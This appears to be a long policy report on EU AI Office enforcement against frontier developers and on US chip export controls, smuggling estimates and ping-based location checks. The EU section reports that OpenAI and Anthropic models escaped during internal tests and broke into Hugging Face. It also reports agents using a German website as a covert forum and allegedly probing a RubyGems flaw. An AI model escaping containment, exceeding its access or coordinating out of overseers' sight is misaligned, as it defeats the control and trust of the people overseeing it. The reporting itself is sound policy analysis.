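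The code's content is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that big technology companies had weakened it during drafting. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers, while some 350 other organisations had less access. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Unequal access matters more here than it would for an ordinary pledge because regulators accept adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, though it doesn't prove that the final text is weak.

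### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

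The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

In October the AI Office took up the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies faced this demand even though they had signed the code.

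By late November, Uuk's newsletter had described the Commission's questions in more detail. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine.

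### Does the Act cover a test before release?

The models escaped during internal tests, which would complicate any formal case. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies here. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Together, these definitions could leave an unreleased model outside the rules, however dangerous it is.

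Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed in June, than for the unreleased model that escaped with it. OpenAI could also object that the break-in happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines.

The duty to report serious incidents has a similar problem, because the Act doesn't make clear how bad an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office, but not a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum, or one in which they targeted RubyGems, an online software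 registry.

Independent security researchers made the RubyGems case public in September, four months after it happened. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. If the Commission wants a broader reading, it will have to set one out in writing or win a case.

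### Some forty people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a late September report in The New York Times that put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 staff. The newspaper found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

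The Office can get some of that knowledge from advisers and contractors. It has a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can call on the Scientific Panel. In 2025 it announced a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it assess systemic risks. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest roughly a hundred times as much in embedded evaluation.

These limits will probably influence which powers the Office uses. A request for information takes the Office little effort because the company does most of the work. An evaluation requires people who can test a frontier model and defend their findings against challenges from its developer. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic alone, so a unit of 40 could not examine every major developer in that depth at once. A developer that expects many requests for information and few evaluations has more reason to prepare good documents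 than to worry that testing will uncover a problem.

### Too slow or too heavy

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also sent the Office a formal report, which weakens the complaint as worded, but either way the information came from OpenAI. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, also said enforcement was "not on the level" it should be.

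In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's main duties by two years because they feared that complex rules would make it harder for European firms to compete with American and Chinese ones. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it let enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begin on time.

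The complaint is weaker against the model rules than against the Act as a whole. The most expensive duties apply to the few companies that train the largest models, and most of those are American or Chinese. Many European firms build products on other companies' models and benefit when the developers have to document and test those models. Smaller European developers have a fair point about fines. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the €15 million ceiling equals 15% of turnover, compared with 3% for the largest companies, although the Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate.

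Competition also affects the regulators. The New York Times found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so might put Europe at a disadvantage if other countries did not follow. They face much the same problem as a developer deciding whether to pause alone. Virkkunen has sought an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI.

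## US export controls on AI chips and the smuggling that followed

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Export controls are meant to stop a developer from getting compute, whereas pledges and statutes are meant to change what it does with the compute it has. The controls aren't safety rules, so a developer in Beijing gets no extra chips however carefully it tests its models.

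### Which chips and which buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, classifies a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

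1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

The 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which was legal. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test with one for performance per unit of chip area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that exporters also had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just under the limit, while consumer chips got an exemption. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400.

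A seller needs a US licence to send controlled AI chips to China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or to any buyer whose parent company is based in such a place, wherever the buyer operates. The parent-company rule dates from November 2023, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The US claims authority over chips made in Taiwan because their production depends on American technology.

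How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review the applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a good reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" it may well approve. BIS can therefore turn a near-ban into a managed trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

### How a server gets lost

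Suppose that in 2025 a server containing eight restricted chips is being shipped to a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia designed the chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan. A server manufacturer builds the machine and sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a company that says it runs the data centre. The server may never pass through an American port, in which case US customs officers can't inspect it. Each seller knows its own customer but may know little about who buys from that customer. If the last company is a front, it can send the server on to China even though everyone's records show a correct delivery.

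BIS might have had no file on this server, because sales to Malaysia did not need a licence in 2025 unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that BIS finds such cases by combining trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and checks on buyers overseas. He says the aim is to break up large smuggling rings, because stopping every diversion (redirecting chips to a forbidden buyer) would be impossible.

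BIS does this work with few people. In 2025 it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad to cover every controlled product, not only chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the agency's whole budget at $191 million and the White House's request for 2026 at $313 million. Only about $55 million a year was for enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported schemes.

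Export controls cost companies much more than they cost the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces them. When the US restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, nearly 29 times BIS's annual budget.

### From order to indictment

The largest prosecution so far concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed another firm, "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro. Company-1 could not store or use so many machines, and a network of brokers allegedly sent most of them on to China.

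The orders totaled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and the indictment implies that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. At some point BIS put shipments to Company-1 on hold. Much later, the Justice Department made its allegations public, indicted several employees and arrested a company executive. The charges remain unproved.

One of BIS's main sources of information is manufacturers, which it relies on to question and report suspicious orders. If the allegations are true, the scheme got around this safeguard because the manufacturer's own staff were arranging the orders. The size of the purchases was still a clue, since a company buying billions of dollars' worth of servers should have the facilities to run them.

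Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has attracted similar suspicions but has not been indicted. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 in Megaspeed's equipment. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or Nvidia may have missed them in its count. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced the company's owners through corporate records and found possible ties to China. House Democrats have since asked for records of the government's investigation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to know whether officials mishandled it.

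Nvidia's position has changed too. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Smugglers can still move a system that heavy by hiring a freight company. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a Fortune commentary, contrasts Huang's statement with his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening and that a vast supply chain had "sources of leakages".

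### Estimating what nobody saw

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's count of 466,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit that gives faster chips more weight. The table shows median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
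|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI derived its figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which involved about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divided the result by the share of smuggling it thought had been detected, using a central guess of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%.

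The assumed detection rate affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 520,000. At 80% the total would be about 160,000, and at 10% it would be 1.3 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%.

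For the other calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added a share for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on cases.

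The agreement between the two calculations provides limited support for either, because both depend on press investigations, some of which covered the same chips. Supermicro and Megaspeed also account for roughly nine-tenths of the compute on the list of cases, and neither case has gone through a court. The three estimates in the table are not independent either, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. The estimates support the conclusion that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't establish whether the total was closer to 300,000 or a million.

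Customs data provide a partly independent check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million H100s, which is high but within Epoch AI's range.

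These figures also allow a rough test of the deterrence condition. US law permits a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler could gain $50 million to $100 million, before expenses, on servers worth $100 million. For the maximum fine of $200 million to outweigh that gain, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 25% at the lower markup and 50% at the higher one. Epoch AI's central guess for that chance is 25%, and BIS would still have to collect the money from a front company. Prison is a stronger threat to people within reach of American courts, but much less of one to dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal.

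### Rules that Washington withdrew

Smugglers are responsible for only part of the flow of chips. The government has also repeatedly changed its mind about what to forbid.

| Date | Decision | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell top AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS revises its performance tests and covers Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
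| January 2025 | BIS issues the "diffusion rule", with licensing worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The US lifts its H20 restriction | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200 sales to China to case-by-case review | Looser |
| July 2026 | The UAE's government and approved firms no longer need licences for advanced chips | Looser |
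| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five licence countries | Tighter |

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, would have closed some of the routes that smugglers used. It set licensing requirements by country tier and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule four months later without enforcing it. BIS did not repeal the text and produce a narrower replacement until November 2026.

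Relaxing export controls can matter more than smuggling. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exporting chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites some researchers' calculation that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so the rule change could legally supply China with more compute than Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years.

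The licences limit shipments to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers, and require an independent laboratory in the US to test a sample of each batch. Applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users out. The laboratory can confirm what a chip is, but not how it is used in China. Tang and Tran expect the conditions on use to be very hard to audit, since American officials have little power inside China and buyers can redirect chips after import.

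The H20 shows the limits of US control over AI chip sales to China. While the US blocked sales of the chip, buyers turned to smugglers, who sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July 2025, according to the Financial Times. The US allowed H20 sales again that July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

Export controls therefore share a weakness with Anthropic's promise to pause, because whoever writes the rule can change it when keeping it becomes harder. Better inspectors would help against Company-1, but they would not affect a decision to approve the sale.

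### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer can train a model by renting time on a cluster in Malaysia, sending in its data over the internet and downloading the finished weights. The chips never enter China, and renting them this way was generally lawful until November 2026, subject to some restrictions on users and uses. Tang and Tran called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the hardware.

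BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, makes export licensing depend partly on who a data centre's customers are. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if the centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. Commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops, are exempt.

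The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. BIS adds together the chips in data centres that operate as one system, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading a job over several buildings. Customers can still avoid it by splitting work among many small, seemingly unrelated rentals. Tang and Tran report that catching this might require much lower thresholds, and cloud companies would then have to examine the accounts of many innocent customers.

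The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS should now have a record of most sales like the one to the hypothetical Malaysian data centre, but that record can't show where the server is a year later. The proposed Chip Security Act would address that with location verification.

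Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the rule without first holding the usual public comment period. The rule came days after a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to Megaspeed, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) linked it to worries about Chinese firms renting chips in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because writing such rules is BIS's main expertise.

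In some ways rented compute is easier to police than physical shipments of chips. Cloud companies already measure what each customer uses, and they can cut off access at once. But BIS still depends on them to find out who owns the customer. The rule also leaves a gap within the United States, because a chip in a Virginia data centre is never exported. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to cloud services more explicitly. Tang and Tran think it could give BIS a clearer basis for restricting foreign users of American data centres.

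SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. This is early evidence that the rule affects companies' decisions, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers will end up with less compute. They may do more of their training in China, as SemiAnalysis expects, and that could increase demand for smuggled chips.

### Slower developers or a faster chip industry

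Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese developers' continued demand for foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates they have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI puts the total sold by the leading chip designers at around 20 million, so China's share would be about 14%. Most of it comes from domestic companies and from cloud services, which BIS has only just restricted.

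Grey-market buyers pay up to double for smuggled Nvidia servers, which suggests that Chinese servers do not do the job as well. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei hoped to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but Epoch AI judged this too few for frontier training in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, because many had defects and several developers had to share them.

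Critics answer that the shortage of American chips guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers. Developers that could buy any Nvidia chip would have little reason to put up with Huawei's software. When they have to buy Chinese chips instead, their money funds better ones. Tang and Tran write that by February 2026 Beijing was reportedly making some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, and had warned firms not to buy abroad unless they had to. They also argue that every new American condition gives China another reason to do without American suppliers.

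The H200 decision loosened American restrictions, so it is a partial test of whether they were the main reason for China's drive towards self-sufficiency. If they were, the drive should have weakened. Tang and Tran saw no sign that it had, though one month is a short trial and Beijing had good reason to expect another reversal. Beijing's earlier limits on the H20 also suggest that looser controls do not weaken the drive. Selling more chips now seems unlikely to keep China dependent on them.

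The controls probably do slow Chinese developers for now. The million H200s that China might buy would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected its own factories to make in 2026, so domestic production could not yet fill the gap. How long this lasts depends on those factories and on whether China can get the machines to equip them. US export law does not cover chips that China designs and makes without American technology, and neither would any location check or built-in limit that Washington might require Nvidia to add.

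## Checking where exported chips are

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. American authorities have already tried a crude form of it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion. A hidden tracker can expose the diversion only of the shipment it is in, so officials have to guess beforehand which shipments to track. Under newer proposals, chips' locations would be checked for as long as the chips run.

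### How a ping limits distance

The leading proposal, ping-based location verification, measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and come back. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that it has never sent before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
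4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on a physical limit. A signal covers 300 km per millisecond at the speed of light in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, the figures that *AI Compute Governance* uses. The message travels the distance twice, so if its speed is v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than v × t ÷ 2. For a 10-millisecond round trip through fibre, that gives

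200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is usually shorter, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from the nearest point of mainland China.

| Round trip | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Is mainland China ruled out? |
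|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went through fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

A 10-millisecond reply proves that the chip is not in mainland China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore, southern Thailand and much of Sumatra are also within 1,000 km of the server. More servers would narrow the area, though not to a single building. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Ruling out China is harder when the chip is near its border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply within 1.5 milliseconds at fibre speed to prove it isn't in China, which leaves little time for processing and network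 delays.

A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because a chip that takes 25 milliseconds to reply could be in Guangdong or on a congested network in Malaysia. IAPS suggests investigating chips that stop reporting, but chips in a warehouse don't report either. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that pings give little information during shipping and storage, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. Officials might therefore learn of a diversion only when a chip misses its first check, weeks or months after it disappeared.

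Pings also cannot show who is using a chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass every location check. Only rules on remote access, such as the one BIS issued in November, address such rentals.

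Even so, a rough location would help BIS decide where to look. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said BIS has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Pings would let BIS set aside chips that had very likely not been smuggled.

### Why CSET preferred pings to inspectors

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of five ways to locate exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

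The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

The security test matters because the person supplying the evidence may be the smuggler. GPS can place a device within a few metres, but IAPS notes that the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and are cheap to fake. Avellar thinks video is useful as a cheaper substitute for a visit, but warns that the owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. An inspector in the room can read serial numbers and choose which cabinet to open.

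CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario.

This is probably because checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing once a server is running, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site and go back later to see whether the chips are still there. But the 10 million scenarios are runs of one model, so "never" applies only within the range of assumptions the researchers chose. The result is also about value for money, so it doesn't show that pings would find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations".

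In its summary of the cost study, CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine pings with small numbers of physical inspections. Avellar suggests a similar arrangement, in which an odd ping result triggers a video call or a visit. That would suit BIS, which has few officers abroad. The White House has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough. Private auditors could do some of the visits, but there is no system for accrediting them.

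The possible effect on smugglers depends on how much pings raise the chance of getting caught. Epoch AI's central guess was that investigators detect 25% of smuggling. If pings exposed half of what they now miss, the chance would rise to

25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%.

That is above the 50% at which the maximum civil fine would outweigh a smuggler's gain even at the highest resale prices. But the "half" is hypothetical, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra risk would deter. An alert also has to lead to a penalty, which it won't if the importer was a shell company that has since vanished.

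### Stolen keys and state-backed buyers

Location checks by ping rely on each chip signing its reply with its own key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract this key, in which case a signed reply would no longer prove that the chip sent it. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

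IAPS expects pings to discourage most smugglers but not the most capable ones. It thinks a central registry of each chip's buyer and approved location would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries. The exception for states matters because some of the final buyers may have a state's help.

Designers must also choose between precision and security. A system that assumes ordinary network speeds can place a chip within a smaller circle, but its result is wrong if the owner has an unusually fast connection. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light removes that risk, but the circle is then 50% wider than one based on fibre speeds, so more honest owners near a border would fail the test.

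A check with these weaknesses can still help. At present, smugglers do not have to do anything to hide a chip's location after delivery. With pings in place, they would have to defeat the check on every chip or let the chips stop responding. If thousands of servers stopped responding after passing through the same reseller, investigators would have an obvious lead.

### What a ping network would cost

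IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The scheme would confirm only that chips were outside restricted countries, and IAPS assumed that existing chips would need no new hardware. Transformer reports the same figure as the cost of the firmware update (a change to the software built into the chip).

Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so even the smaller network would cost more in its first year than the original estimate allowed for several years. The network might be cheaper if it could use existing data centres. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips ran on servers that Google already rents out.

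Even the higher cost estimate is small per chip. If the network covered only 100,000 chips, it would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips to Russia, worth $300 million in total, or up to $37,500 each. At that price, a year of checks would cost at most about a third of 1% of the chip's value.

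The server rental fee covers only the measurements. Staff must also keep the registry up to date, protect the servers, sort false alarms from real ones and inspect suspicious sites. The cost of this work depends on how many chips fail the test even though they are where their owners say they are. The $1 million estimate also excludes any sales that American companies might lose.

### The Chip Security Act

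The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's bill would also make exporters report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

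The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The first version gave companies 180 days to comply. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose the requirement.

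Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and pings among the options the Commerce Department could choose under the act. Some flexibility is necessary, because a data centre that is disconnected from the internet for security reasons cannot answer a ping. But a statement by the company that owns the chips does not verify where they are. If the department accepted such statements widely, the act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already produce.

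Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal background, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The wording doesn't prevent the department from ordering surprise inspections, so officials could correct this fault without going back to Congress.

The bill also limits what the department can demand. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside an approved area. Without either, a chip found in the wrong country would keep running while officials decided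 what to do.

By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

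One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. A stricter ban gives smugglers more reason to supply those chips, so location checks would matter more if both measures passed.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Chipmakers have publicly doubted that the law could work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

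Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less doubtful. Newsroom America relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But one of the company's products supports Foster's account. Since 2025 Nvidia has offered Fleet Intelligence, data-centre software that can confirm a chip's identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays.

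On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling, Nvidia made this software compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

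Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which shows that location checks can operate at a useful scale. But Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say whether customers must install the software on equipment they already own. Chips that smugglers already hold will presumably stay outside the scheme.

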